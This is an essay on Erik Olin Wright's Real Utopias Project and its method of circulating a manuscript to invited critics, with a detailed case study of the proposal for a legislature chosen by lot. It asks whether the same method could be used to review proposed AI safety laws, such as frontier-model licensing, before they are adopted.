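# Reviewing AI safety regulation before adoption by the Real Utopias method of manuscript and critical essays

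## What is the Real Utopias Project, and what would it mean to test a regulation by its method?

The Real Utopias Project is a series of academic conferences and books about radical changes to social institutions, such as an unconditional income for every resident or a legislature chosen by lot. The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1947–2019) began it in 1991 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Wright wrote in *The Real Utopias Project* (2010) that the organisers of each conference chose a manuscript proposing one such change and invited 15 to 20 scholars to write essays on it, which the group then discussed and revised for publication. The same procedure might also help find faults in proposed laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) before a legislature passes them.

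Wright joined Wisconsin's sociology department in 1976 and worked mainly on class and Marxist theory. He also directed the department's A. E. Havens Center, a research centre that sponsored the conferences. The Center added his name to its own in the spring of 2019, a few months after his death, according to its short biography *Erik Olin Wright*. Verso publishes the books. The Real Utopias Project's web page listed six in 2018, on subjects from market socialism to the division of work within families.

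### The objection that Wright wanted to answer

Wright thought the left had lost confidence in its ability to change society. By 2010, he wrote, most intellectuals found it naive to suppose that anyone could change society deeply enough to end its worst inequalities. He saw this pessimism as an obstacle in itself, because people do not work for changes they believe impossible. He wanted to counter it with specific proposals, detailed enough for a sceptic to argue with, because inspiring talk would not be enough.

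The project's name is a deliberate contradiction. Thomas More coined "utopia" in the sixteenth century as a pun on two Greek phrases, "no place" and "good place". In *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias* (2012), Wright kept the sense of "good place" and tried to drop "no place". A real utopia is a design for an institution that embodies high ideals and also takes account of side effects, self-destructive tendencies and conflicts between values.

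Side effects mattered so much to Wright because the main conservative case against radical reform rests on them. As he described it, conservatives may have no objection to the radical's goals, but they argue that existing institutions, whatever their flaws, developed slowly through trial and error, and that those which lasted did so because they have some merit. On this view, replacing them wholesale has consequences that nobody foresaw, and the bad ones outweigh the good that the reformer intended. The economist Friedrich Hayek called the belief that people can shape society as they wish the "fatal conceit". Wright reduced Hayek's case to two claims: the unintended harms of deliberate change are generally greater than its unintended benefits, and the harms grow with the size of the change. He admitted that Hayek had not put them in quite these terms.

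Wright disagreed with Hayek's conclusion but treated the argument with respect. His list of additional readings for *Sociology 929*, a 2008 seminar on real utopias at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, included some 46 pages of Hayek's book. One of his replies was that conservatives have their own grand designs, such as the World Bank's structural adjustment programmes, which he blamed for havoc in many poor countries, and the "shock therapy" that was meant to turn command economies into market ones. This is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it is a weak defence of large designs because two more examples with ugly side effects support Hayek's argument.

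The project itself offers the better reply. Marxists had traditionally said that revolutionaries could work out the principles of a new society in advance and deal with surprises as they came. Wright wanted people to look for the surprises while the design was still on paper. Hayek would presumably have answered that the dangerous consequences are the ones no panel of scholars can foresee, and Wright granted that it was somewhat plausible that bigger projects are harder to predict. How much informed critics can foresee is an empirical question, and it matters as much for a law on AI as for market socialism.

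### Desirability, viability, achievability

In *Compass Points*, Wright (2006) set out a hierarchy of three tests for judging proposals. A change is desirable if, supposing it worked, it would make the world better as judged by the right values. It is viable if, once in place, it would keep producing the results its supporters wanted and would not be undone by its own side effects. Its achievability depends on how it could be brought about, including the strength of the people for and against it. Many desirable changes are not viable, and some viable ones are not achievable.

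Unconditional basic income shows how a proposal could pass one test and fail another. Under this proposal, the state pays every legal resident enough to live above the poverty line and asks for no work in return. Someone who cares about equal access to a decent life may well find it desirable. Wright thought its viability depends on the country. A generous basic income might last where people have a strong work ethic and a sense of obligation to one another, but might fail in a society of isolated consumers. Whether any parliament would vote for it is a separate question.

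Hayek's objection is about viability. Central planning, the best-known failure on Wright's own side, was also a failure of viability, because its perverse effects defeated the aims that had made socialists want it.

Wright put viability ahead of achievability because he considered it hopeless to predict what would be politically possible decades ahead (his example, in 2012, was 2040). He also thought that a convincing case for viability makes a change more achievable, because people support plans they expect to work. Physical limits do not depend on belief in this way; nothing could travel faster than light even before Einstein.

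The first of these reasons does not apply to a bill already before a legislature. Forecasts of its prospects need to look only months ahead, and sponsors, lobbyists and journalists are already making them. Viability is the test most likely to be neglected for such a bill, so Wright's order of priorities still makes sense, though for a different reason.

### Who is owed a blueprint?

The philosopher Harry Brighouse, a friend of Wright's who contributed to several of the volumes, has given the most direct argument that such scrutiny is a duty. *If you’re a socialist you need the Real Utopias Project* (Brighouse 2021), the draft conclusion of an essay that later appeared in a Verso collection on Wright's work, argues that radicals ask other people to make sacrifices and to risk everything going wrong. Those people cannot judge whether the risk is worth taking unless they can see a design. Brighouse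 points out that nobody would ask a family to pay for rebuilding their house without showing them a blueprint. Respect for the family requires a plan that its designers have already examined hard and that the family may revise or refuse. The duty grows with the stakes, because asking people to make larger sacrifices for a sketchier plan shows them more contempt.

Wright was wary of the word "blueprint". Brighouse reports that he considered calling the project "Society by Design" early on, but dropped the title because it suggested a technocratic elite handing down plans from above. Wright also agreed with Marx that detailed plans for a future society are often fantasies. When he commissioned proposals for the 2012 meeting of the American Sociological Association, his *A Sketch of the Real Utopias Theme and Program* (2012) told contributors to set out the core principles of an institution,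 which it said did not generally mean a detailed blueprint.

Several readers of Brighouse's post questioned its argument. One asked why only socialists should owe people a design, and Brighouse agreed that the standard holds for any design. The argument can therefore apply to AI regulation, where a badly made rule could impose costs on companies or fail to protect the public. Another reader, who had worked with engineering blueprints, said that nobody should trust a drawing until tests have confirmed it, and a third asked whether Brighouse had noticed that the house was on fire.

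The complaint about the fire is hardest to answer for AI, where many who want regulation want it quickly. It does not defeat Brighouse's argument, since a bad plan can make a fire worse, but it does mean that every month of scrutiny has the drawback of delaying regulation. The engineer's remark raises a problem that more time would not solve, because criticism on paper can expose a fault in a design but cannot show that the design works.

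Another mismatch is that Wright's authors wrote about principles and left the fine detail for later, whereas a bill has to state which companies it covers, what they must do and by when, and who may punish them. A sound principle can fail on any of these points, so critics of a bill would have to examine the details that Wright preferred to leave open.

### The AI rules in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, the developer's revenue, or both. California's 2025 law, for example, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

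A licensing regime forbids a company to train or release certain models without a regulator's prior approval. Most countries already regulate medicines this way, barring manufacturers from selling a new drug until an agency has judged the evidence. A duty to publish safety plans or report accidents is much lighter, because the company can go ahead without permission.

Compute governance regulates AI through the chips and computing power that developers need. Advanced chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, so they are easier to count and control than software. Compute governance includes export controls on chips, as well as compute thresholds, which are the amounts of training computation above which legal duties begin.

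In December 2026, the US Congress had before it proposals to control frontier models. One Senate draft came close to licensing. It would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override (preempt) state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

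### Review before publication and review before adoption

The Havens Wright Center's *Real Utopias Project* starts with a manuscript, moves through essays, discussion, revision and a concluding essay by the original author, and ends with a book. The critics reviewed a proposal before publication, and their criticism succeeded if it produced a better argument. The conferences did not vet policies that a government was about to adopt.

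Pre-adoption review is organised criticism of a proposal by outsiders before it becomes binding law or policy. Legislators and officials have to act on the criticism, and they may have neither the time nor the wish to reopen a text that took months to negotiate. Mistakes also do more harm in law than in a book, where a reviewer can point out a weak argument. A badly drafted definition in a statute binds everyone it covers until a court narrows it or the legislature has enough votes to amend it.

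The purposes differ too. Wright set up the conferences to keep radical ideas alive and make them more credible, so a critic who improved a proposal served the project's aim. A legislature may need to hear that it should drop a proposal. It is therefore an open question whether Wright's procedure would also work for reviewing regulation, and in particular whether it could find the faults in licensing and compute-governance proposals in time to fix them.

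Testing a regulation in this way differs greatly from the stress tests that regulators run on banks. In a typical stress test, the regulator writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with 10 percent unemployment and a collapse in house prices, then uses a model to estimate each bank's losses and checks whether its remaining capital stays above a required minimum. Every bank faces the same scenario, the result is a number, and another analyst with the same data and model should get the same result.

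In a written critique, each critic decides where the proposal is likely to fail and argues the point from evidence, theory or the record of similar institutions, without a fixed scenario or an agreed model. A critic of a licensing bill can dispute the choice of scenario, what the threshold measures, or the aim of the law itself, all of which a bank examiner running a stress test would take as given. However, written critiques have no pass mark. Two able critics may contradict each other, and a fault may go unmentioned because nobody in the group thought of it.

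## How does a Real Utopias manuscript pass through its critics?

Under Wright's procedure, critics wrote first and then met for about three days. Critics who talk before they write may settle too soon on the same few complaints, but those who work entirely alone can all miss the same fault.

### Choosing a manuscript and inviting its critics

The procedure starts with an anchor manuscript, which sets out the proposal and which everyone responds to. Wright wanted it to be provocative and to outline a radical change. A shared text keeps the critics on one subject. Without it, 20 scholars invited to discuss gender equality would probably each bring a paper on their own research, and nobody would have a proposal to defend.

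Radical manuscripts are harder to judge, though. The anchor manuscript for the 2006 conference on gender proposed paid parental leave, limits on working hours and public childcare. Harry Brighouse, in *Rethinking Gender Egalitarianism* (2007), wrote that he would have preferred something more utopian, but he suspected that the modesty was unavoidable because detailed claims about arrangements far from anything feasible in the next few years are hard to defend.

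Good manuscripts also seem to have been scarce. In 2010 Wright was planning four more conferences, on capitalism, the social economy, schooling and the media, but warned that the plans depended on the manuscripts becoming available. None of the four had become a volume in the series by 2024.

Some manuscripts had already received a good deal of criticism before the formal procedure began. The sociologist Fred Block wrote one of two anchors for a 2018 conference on finance. In *Redefining Socialism* (2015), he described an early version as a substantial revision of a 2014 article and thanked Wright for comments on several drafts. He then discussed it at a 14-person seminar, the notes of which are in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Democratizing Finance* (2015). The Belgian sociologist Isabelle Ferreras lectured at Madison on her plan to give workers a governing chamber in large firms,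 and also joined Wright's graduate seminar. According to her *The Urgency of Making Workers Citizens* (2018), this was nearly three years before the conference on the plan. The invited critics therefore probably never saw some of the early drafts' weakest points.

The next step is to choose critics with different kinds of expertise. A plan for pension funds can fail for legal or financial reasons, and few people can judge both. Ten months before the 2004 pensions conference, Wright (2003) set out an agenda in *Using Pensions for Social Control of Capitalist Investment* that divided up the work. The anchor, by Robin Blackburn, proposed using pension funds to give the public more control over investment. Some papers would comment on it, while others would offer different designs, review earlier attempts, or attack the whole idea of investing pensions for political ends. Planning for such an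 attack was sensible because critics who only comment on a manuscript can easily take its aim for granted.

The critics included activists as well as academics. In 2017 Wright and John Gastil, of Pennsylvania State University, proposed a legislative chamber chosen by lot, a method known as sortition. The blog Equality by Lot (2017) reported that activists attended the workshop on their proposal, including Brett Hennig, the director of a foundation that promotes sortition.

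### Writing, reading and meeting

The critics' response essays ranged from short point-by-point critiques to long papers on a single theme. Those for the pensions conference ran from 5 to 35 pages. A point-by-point critique is good for catching errors in the text, whereas a longer paper can bring in what the manuscript left out. Ewald Engelen's response to Blackburn, for example, added a "cautionary tale" about a Swedish plan of the 1970s for union-run funds to gradually gain control of companies. Opponents attacked the plan until the final version had none of its radical features.

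Many responses added to the proposals or offered rival plans more than they criticised. *Introduction to the Special Issue* (Block 2019) described four of the five published commentaries on the finance manuscripts as suggesting other approaches. One author wanted to end the independence of central banks, and another favoured nationalising private banks. Some respondents defended the proposal. *Strong Gender Egalitarianism* (Brighouse and Wright 2007) supported incentives for fathers to do more childcare, even if these somewhat limited women's choices. Such essays can enrich a book, but an essay that recommends a different law is less useful to a legislator who needs to know whether a clause will work.

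Everyone received the essays well before the meeting. Wright wanted people discussing any one paper to be able to draw on the arguments in all of them. If the critics had first seen the papers at the meeting, the authors would have spent much of it presenting them, and few people would have had time to notice where two critics contradicted each other.

The meetings left little time for each paper. The Institute for Futures Studies' programme for the 2021 conference on Ferreras's proposal, *Democratizing the Corporation*, listed 14 papers over three days. Most of them shared an 80-minute session with another paper. The organisers kept 50 minutes at the end for general discussion of the proposal and half an hour for next steps.

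People can find out what a disagreement depends on faster by talking in person than by exchanging essays. At the gender conference, Brighouse noticed that some participants opposed generous parental leave because they expected women to take more of it than men and so fall behind at work. The participants also disagreed about whether men would ever do their share of childcare. So the disagreement over leave depended partly on a prediction about men's behaviour, which evidence could help to settle.

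Brighouse also changed his mind about Rosalyn Baxandall's account of a grassroots campaign for daycare in New York City. It had interested him least of the papers beforehand, but he found the presentation moving. Wright did not list Baxandall among the book's contributors.

### Who revises what?

The critics revise their essays, and the manuscript's author adds a concluding essay. Wright wrote only that participants had "an opportunity to revise their essays". The Havens Wright Center describes the papers as revised in light of the discussion, but "papers" may or may not include the manuscript. Neither description includes a requirement that the author rewrite the proposal.

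Authors could still revise their work after a conference. Archon Fung and Wright revised their introductory essay on participatory government for the book that followed the 2000 conference, according to the Real Utopias Project's web page. Participants in a conference called "Rethinking Redistribution" pointed out that "redistribution" suggests a natural distribution of income that exists before the state interferes. Wright agreed, and the book became *Redesigning Distribution*, by Ackerman, Alstott and Van Parijs (2003 draft).

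Revision lets critics drop objections that the meeting has answered and sharpen the rest. This can take months. Brighouse and Wright's essay is dated nine months after the conference. Without the author's concluding essay, readers would not know which objections the author accepted. The 2003 draft of *Redesigning Distribution*, for example, contained two proposals and seven commentaries but a reply from only one side, by the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs.

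If an author quietly repaired the manuscript, the critics would be attacking faults that readers could no longer find, which is a good reason to leave it alone. But the book can then print a faulty proposal at the front and concede the fault at the back. Even a frank reply to a bill's critics does little good unless somebody also amends the bill.

Verso then publishes the proposal, the critiques and the reply together, so that outsiders can see what problems the participants found and judge whether the reply is good.

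A selection usually appeared first in the journal *Politics & Society*. The issues for the first two books came out in December of the conference year. Later issues took a year or two but preceded the books by one to three years. Publishing sooner meant including fewer critics. For *Legislature by Lot*, Gastil and Wright (2018) introduced a journal issue with six articles from their workshop, whereas the book has 14 chapters of response. The 2023 issue on Isabelle Ferreras's proposal likewise had only five responses and an introduction.

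### The conferences and the books

Eleven conferences between 1991 and 2021 led to nine volumes. The respondents in the table are all the contributors Wright listed, except those who wrote the proposal. The names for sortition come from the contents pages of *Legislature by Lot* (Gastil and Wright, 2019). The numbers for the last two books come from the publisher's descriptions, which give six responses for Block's *Democratizing Finance* and twelve experts for *Democratizing the Corporation* (Ferreras, Malleson and Rogers, 2024).

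| Conference | Proposal | Book | Gap in years | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Unconditional basic income | None in the series | – | – |
| 1992 | A role in government for voluntary associations | 1995 | 3 | 11 |
| 1994 | Market socialism with share coupons | 1996 | 2 | 16 |
| 1995 | Redistributing assets instead of income | 1999 | 4 | 16 |
| 2000 | Citizen participation in government | 2003 | 3 | 10 |
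| 2002 | Basic income or a single large grant | 2005 or 2006 | 3 or 4 | 9 |
| 2004 | Pension funds as a control on investment | None | – | 10 (at the conference) |
| 2006 | Equal sharing of paid work and childcare | 2009 | 3 | 19 |
| 2017 | A legislative chamber chosen by lot | 2019 | 2 | 23 |
| 2018 | Democratic control of credit | 2022 | 4 | 6 (responses) |
| 2021 | A workers' chamber in large firms | 2024 | 3 | 12 |

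The gap between conference and book averages about three years. The sortition volume took 19 months, from September 2017 to April 2019, and Hockett and Block's *Democratizing Finance* (2022) took 43. These figures leave out the work before the conference, which could matter just as much for a subject that changes as fast as AI. For example, the finance book came out nearly seven years after the 2015 seminar on the subject.

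Wright's own pages wrongly date the conference on redistribution to 2003. UW–Madison's *Conference explore possible utopias* (2002) announced it for 2–5 May 2002, and Wright wrote *Basic Income, Stakeholder Grants, and Class Analysis* (2002) for it. He may have taken the later date from the first draft of the book, dated May 2003. He also dated the finished book inconsistently, to 2005 in his overview and to 2006 in *Two redistributive proposals*.

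Counts of the volumes also vary. *Corporate Democracy and the Role of Worker Co-Governance*, New Labor Forum's review of the corporation book, counts ten. The tenth is presumably *Envisioning Real Utopias*, Wright's 2010 book on the theory behind the project, which did not come from one of these conferences.

### Departures from the usual pattern

In 1994 the main manuscript was a book already in print, *A Future for Socialism*, by the economist John Roemer. Roemer proposed giving every adult an equal number of coupons, the only currency that could buy company shares. People could trade shares for coupons but not sell coupons for dollars, so the rich could not buy up everyone else's stake. Critics can study a finished book more thoroughly than a draft, but their objections come too late to change it, so the author can respond only in later work.

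The 2000 conference replaced most of the critiques with case studies. Fung and Wright set out a model of participatory government and a list of problems it might run into, and other authors used these to examine experiments already under way. In Milwaukee, for instance, employers, unions and community groups were working together to improve jobs and training. Case studies partly satisfy the engineer who told Brighouse that nobody should trust an untested drawing. But the people who know an experiment best may have a stake in it, as in Milwaukee, where the research centre that studied the scheme was helping to run it.

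The 2002 conference compared two rival proposals. Van Parijs argued for an unconditional basic income. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott wanted to give every American a single grant of about $80,000 at adulthood, funded by a yearly wealth tax of roughly 2 percent. Wright pointed out that the two are partly interchangeable, because a person could invest the grant to produce an income or save the income to build up a grant. The proposals differ most when someone wastes the money, because that person bears the loss under the grant plan but keeps receiving payments under a basic income.

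Comparing two rival proposals makes it harder to dismiss one merely for being imperfect, since the other has faults too. It can also leave their shared assumptions unexamined. Barbara Bergmann avoided this in her commentary by comparing basic income with a third option, a Swedish-style welfare state.

The finance conference also had two anchors, but one built on the other. Robert Hockett, a law professor at Cornell, argued that banks resemble franchisees, because the government gives them the authority to create credit and backs that credit. Block started from this argument and proposed that the government use the same power to support non-profit lenders. An objection to Hockett's account of banking could therefore weaken Block's proposal.

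Two conferences produced no volume in the series. Van Parijs took up the themes of the 1991 meeting in a separate collection, *Arguing for Basic Income*. *Politics & Society* printed two papers from the pensions conference. One was the anchor manuscript, *The Global Pension Crisis* (Blackburn 2006), which appeared two years after the meeting. Most of the critics' work on pensions was therefore never published in the usual form, alongside the proposal and the author's reply. Wright also organised workshops on cooperatives in Barcelona and Buenos Aires in 2015, but these were research meetings with no central manuscript to criticise.

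### Royalties, and the project after Wright

All royalties from the books go into a fund for later conferences and books, so the authors and critics earn nothing from sales. The fund helps pay for the criticism of the next proposal.

Wright learned in April 2018 that he had leukaemia, according to Jacobin's *A Real Utopian in Practice and Theory* (2019). He still organised the finance workshop that July. He died on 23 January 2019, while the participants were preparing their papers for publication. Three of the nine volumes came out after his death.

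Tee Malleson, a scholar of social justice at King's University College in Ontario, took over as coordinator at Wright's wish, according to the Havens Wright Center's page *Tee Malleson*. Malleson, who is named as Tom Malleson on the 2024 volume, had been one of the critics of the sortition proposal. The 2021 conference kept the lead essay and the invited critics but took place online. The Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm hosted it with money from a Swedish research foundation and announced in *Democratizing the Corporation* (2021) that only invited people could attend.

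## Did the critics change the proposals?

In the best-documented case, the critics changed the authors' advice on where to start but barely changed the design. John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright took their plan for a legislative chamber of randomly chosen citizens to a workshop in September 2017, then published it in a journal in 2018 and in *Legislature by Lot* in 2019. They kept the main features that critics had attacked.

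### A chamber chosen by lot

Gastil and Wright objected to elections mainly because campaigns favour people with money and large egos, and because the winners take office already committed to party positions that debate is unlikely to change. They proposed to keep one elected chamber and add a second, with equal powers, filled by lottery from the adult population.

In a draft of the plan, Gastil and Wright proposed terms of either two years, with the option of a second term, or five years, with about a fifth of the chamber leaving each year. Members would earn as much as elected legislators. Before the main training began, each could accept three months' pay to drop out, an idea borrowed from the online retailer Zappos, where about one trainee in seven takes the money. Sitting members could keep their committee seats, while newcomers would rank the vacancies and enter a lottery for them.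 Final votes would be secret, so that anyone who bribed a member could not check how that member had voted.

Their reasons for keeping an elected chamber seem slightly at odds with their complaints. They wrote that parties give people without wealth a way to organise, and that some conflicts need bargaining between representatives with the authority to strike a deal. They also wrote that elections let politicians learn the job in local office before seeking higher office.

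### Dating the draft

Showing what the workshop changed requires the text from before it. The International Observatory on Participatory Democracy has a draft on its website, but it very probably dates from after the workshop. Brett Hennig, who took part, wrote that the meeting would run from 15 to 17 September and that Gastil and Wright had drafted the main proposal. The draft cites a speech that Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, gave in September 2017. Annan could have spoken a few days before the workshop, but the pages also carry a heading for the special issue in which the workshop's papers appeared a year later, which suggests that the authors were already preparing the text for publication.

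At least two of the critics worked from a different text. In *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, Owen and Smith (2018) cite a 2017 manuscript that had the terms of office on page 17, where the draft has them on page 10. They also quote a sentence, missing from the draft, in which Gastil and Wright praised randomly chosen groups for finding workable solutions to "the policy problems placed on their agendas". Owen and Smith focused on the last few words, in which Gastil and Wright admit that somebody else had chosen the problems. If the manuscript is the older text, as seems likely, Gastil and Wright may have cut the sentence in response, or just to save space.

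The surviving texts are therefore better evidence of what the workshop left in place than of what it removed. For the 2018 article, Gastil and Wright wrote a new opening and added a four-point summary of the plan. One point gives each chamber the power to initiate legislation, and another has members serving "for a number of years". Owen and Smith wanted to remove both features, but Gastil and Wright, who had heard the objections by then, put both on the second page.

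### The case for shorter terms and a smaller job

Owen and Smith agreed that lotteries should have a larger place in politics, but they objected that they had found no precedent for ordinary citizens holding wide legislative power for years at a time. Athens combined the lottery with rapid rotation. Its Council of Five Hundred served for one year, groups of fifty took turns doing the main work, each for a tenth of the year, and a new chairman was drawn by lot every day. Courts sat for a single day. Modern citizens' assemblies are also brief. The one British Columbia held on its voting system met on about a dozen weekends.

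Owen and Smith expected lobbyists to cultivate members who stay for years and keep the same committee seat. Elected politicians face the same pressure, but party discipline limits what a lobbyist can get from any one of them, and a citizen drawn by lot has no party. Owen and Smith also thought that secret votes could make corruption easier, because neither colleagues nor the public could hold a member to account. Gastil and Wright wanted secret votes to make bribes a bad investment. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from the history of short-lived assemblies which would be larger.

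The other half of the objection concerned the power to choose which problems to work on. Someone must collect ideas for laws and discard most of them. If expert staff do this, power passes to the staff. If experienced members do it, they become more powerful than the rest, and lobbyists know whom to target. If factions do it, the chamber starts to resemble the elected one it was meant to correct. Owen and Smith said they could find no example of a randomly chosen body that had set an agenda well. That seems too strong, since they describe the Athenian Council preparing the business of the citizens' Assembly.

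The criticism is hard to answer because fixing one of the two problems makes the other worse. Shorter terms and random assignment to tasks would protect members from lobbyists, but a chamber whose members leave after a few weeks could hardly develop a programme of its own.

Owen and Smith accepted the consequence and proposed a different institution. A lottery would choose a pool of 6,000 citizens, the same size as the pool from which Athens filled its courts. Further lotteries would draw groups of 150 to 300 from the pool and assign each group to a single issue. The groups would only judge proposals from elsewhere, at first mainly from the elected chamber. Owen and Smith suggested several voting rules, including one under which 60 percent support would pass a bill, less than 40 percent would defeat it, and anything in between would send it back.

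Gastil and Wright's draft answers plans of this kind, though they were responding to another scholar, Alexander Guerrero, who had proposed separate random legislatures for separate issues. They argued that only a permanent assembly with a general remit would have time to weigh one policy against another. This is a reasonable defence of the long term, but it gives no protection against the lobbyists.

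### Where the authors gave way

Other critics disagreed about whether to keep an elected chamber. Bouricius (2018), in *Why Hybrid Bicameralism Is Not Right for Sortition*, argued that the supposed benefits of keeping elections were illusory. Hennig also questioned the elected chamber, but Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote that she would oppose any legislature based entirely on lot. James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, doubted that a random sample should act as a full-time second chamber. In the abstract that Equality by Lot (2018) reprinted, he preferred to convene one briefly before, during or after other stages of lawmaking.

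When critics contradict each other this much, authors can easily leave their proposals unchanged. Gastil and Wright's plan fell between the views of critics who wanted to abolish elections and critics who wanted a much weaker role for the lottery, so any concession to one group would have moved the plan further from the other.

The French reviewer Buge (2019), in *Une assemblée parlementaire tirée au sort ?*, described several more objections. Tee Malleson pointed to a problem of scale. The assemblies researchers had studied lasted a few days and had no power to decide anything, so nobody had much reason to bribe their members. Pierre-Étienne Vandamme and four colleagues warned that elections and lotteries rest on rival ideas of representation that undermine each other. Dimitri Courant was mostly favorable in his chapter of Gastil and Wright's book, but he saw a risk of corruption in their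 combination of a broad agenda and long service. He also saw advantages in compulsory service, because the people who accept an invitation will differ from the population.

| Issue | Critics who raised it | What Gastil and Wright did |
|---|---|---|
| How to introduce the chamber | Fishkin, Burks and Kies, and others | Accepted a gradual approach in the concluding chapter |
| Length of service | Owen and Smith | Kept terms of two or five years in the book |
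| Power to initiate laws | Owen and Smith | Kept it, and stated it in the 2018 summary |
| Retaining an elected chamber | Hennig, Bouricius | Kept the elected chamber |
| Secret votes, caucuses and lasting committee seats | Owen and Smith | Kept all three in the draft |
| Voluntary service | Courant | Relied on good pay to attract people |
| Conflict between the chambers | Vandamme and colleagues, Owen and Smith | Called for a reconciliation process in the draft but did not design one |
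| Lack of evidence from a comparable body | Malleson | Could not settle it without a chamber to study |

The clear concession is in the first row. Many contributors wanted governments to build up experience with temporary assemblies on single subjects, and Deven Burks and Raphaël Kies feared that a failed chamber would discredit lotteries for years. According to Buge, Gastil and Wright endorsed the gradual approach in their final reply, which made it the recommended way to begin. The concession was small, because their draft had already suggested that the idea "might gain stature gradually through lower-stakes institutions", although it listed this route last, after replacing Britain's House of Lords and the lower house in New Hampshire.

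The clearest trace of the workshop is in an essay by two critics, Owen and Smith. They argue that experienced politicians in the elected chamber would try to discredit the randomly selected one, and they thank Bouricius for stressing this at the workshop. Arash Abizadeh, another respondent, later published his own case for a randomly selected second chamber in *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* (2021), where he thanks Gastil for comments. In a podcast interview soon after the workshop, summarised in Equality by Lot's *3.3 Legislature by Lot with Professor John Gastil*, Gastil called the event "a deliberation about deliberation". This fits the record quite well, since the participants exchanged arguments and went on to develop their own plans, with little sign that anyone was negotiating amendments to a common text.

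### Two cases with less room to change

John Roemer's coupon socialism could not change in response to the 1994 conference because it was already a published book. Some of the objections would not have altered it anyway. Michael Burawoy, a sociologist who had worked in Russian factories, argued that coupon socialism never stood a chance in Russia because the political conditions were missing. Roemer could accept all of that without changing his proposal. His thinking did change later, from a coupon plan that assumed people were largely self-interested to work in the 2010s in which he modelled a socialism where they cooperate. That work came so long after the conference that it is hard to credit the conference with the change.

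Isabelle Ferreras's plan drew one objection that a drafter could use and one that called for a different theory. Under the plan, a large firm has one chamber for its shareholders and another for its workers, and management needs a majority in both. The economist Marc Fleurbaey objected that the chambers could block each other. Ferreras had included the double veto on purpose. *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), the book behind the plan, compares firms to states in which a second house forced a ruling class to share power. By that reasoning, the threat of deadlock makes shareholders bargain. But a firm that must answer a takeover bid by a deadline still needs a rule for breaking a tie.

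David Ellerman, who has written about workplace democracy since the 1970s, objected to Ferreras's concept of the firm. He has long argued that nobody owns a firm as such. In his view, whoever hires the other parties owns the product and bears the costs, and workers could do the hiring. If he is right, a permanent chamber for shareholders concedes too much to them. Ferreras's theory separates the corporation, which is the shareholders' legal vehicle, from the firm, which also includes the people who work in it. Their disagreement therefore starts with what a firm is, before who should govern it, and no amendment could settle that. The proposal kept its two chambers despite both objections, and the 2024 book has "the bicameral firm" in its subtitle.

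### How adversarial were the critics?

The contents page of *Legislature by Lot* lists 14 chapters by respondents, but Verso advertises 16 essays responding to Gastil and Wright. Verso probably counted everything except the lead essay, including Wright's postscript and the authors' conclusion.

Five of the 14 chapters favour a rival design or a different route: those by Fishkin, Owen and Smith, Burks and Kies, Hennig, and Bouricius. The other nine broadly support a random chamber beside an elected one, or start from that arrangement and examine its difficulties. In *From Deliberative to Radical Democracy?*, for example, Sintomer questioned the claim that lotteries have always served democracy, but still found a legislature chosen by lot promising. Mansbridge and Malleson had more serious worries. None of the 14 seems to be by someone who thinks that randomly chosen citizens should have no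 part in making law.

The choice of participants explains this. They were scholars and activists, several of whom wrote for the sortition blog Equality by Lot. None was a serving legislator. Bouricius, who came closest, had sat in Vermont's House of Representatives in the 1990s and was among the participants most hostile to elections.

Legislators would have brought a different attitude. Vandamme and his colleagues reported a 2017 survey in which 77 percent of the Belgian members of parliament who replied opposed a chamber chosen by lot, compared with 40 percent of citizens. Only 15 percent of the members were in favour, including most of the Greens. Self-interest must explain some of this opposition, since the plan would halve the number of elected chambers in many countries. But members of parliament also know from experience how a committee chair keeps a bill from reaching a vote and how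 two chambers behave when each wants the other to take the blame, which the book's critics mostly had to reason about from outside.

There were no conservatives among the critics either. The main essay presents the chamber as a repair to democracy that people of any party could support. In the postscript, however, Wright argued that citizens drawn by lot would be more receptive than politicians to redistribution and to limits on the power of capital. He predicted that wealthy elites would resist the reform for this reason. Even if Wright was right about the citizens, a conservative reader would have asked whether the authors were recommending a neutral procedure or one they expected to favor their own policies, and would have wanted safeguards in the second case.

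Critics who share a proposal's aim have a reason to look for faults that can be repaired, which is a good reply to the charge that these critics were too friendly. Owen and Smith wanted lotteries to succeed, so they read the rules for committee seats and worked out how a lobbyist would exploit them. An opponent could have rejected the plan on the ground that voters cannot remove lawmakers they never chose, and might never have reached the committee rules. The authors also cannot dismiss sympathetic critics as people who would object to any version.

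The reply holds for faults in institutional design. It is weaker for assumptions that all the participants share, such as the belief that trained facilitators and balanced briefings can make a random group competent. A few years later, Bagg (2022) challenged that belief, arguing that any education thorough enough to prepare citizens for general lawmaking would give facilitators and shrewd elites so many chances to manipulate them that the harm could outweigh the benefits. This counts against both Gastil and Wright's compulsory training and Owen and Smith's plan, which also relies on facilitators and expert briefings. Owen and Smith had worried about capture by experts, but they expected random assignment to reduce the risk.

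Bagg also wanted to choose citizens by lottery, but for the narrower job of guarding against corruption, where their independence is useful. His example suggests that a review needs at least one critic who doubts the common premise, and that such a critic can still be constructive. Experiments on dissent test more directly how much a committed opponent adds.

### Have governments adopted any of the proposals?

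No government has enacted one of the project's designs in full as a result of its review. Buge noted in 2019 that a parliamentary chamber chosen by lot had never existed, even in Athens, which divided power among many randomly chosen bodies. The German-speaking part of Belgium set up a permanent citizens' council that year, but the council cannot pass laws and can only start assemblies and follow up on their recommendations.

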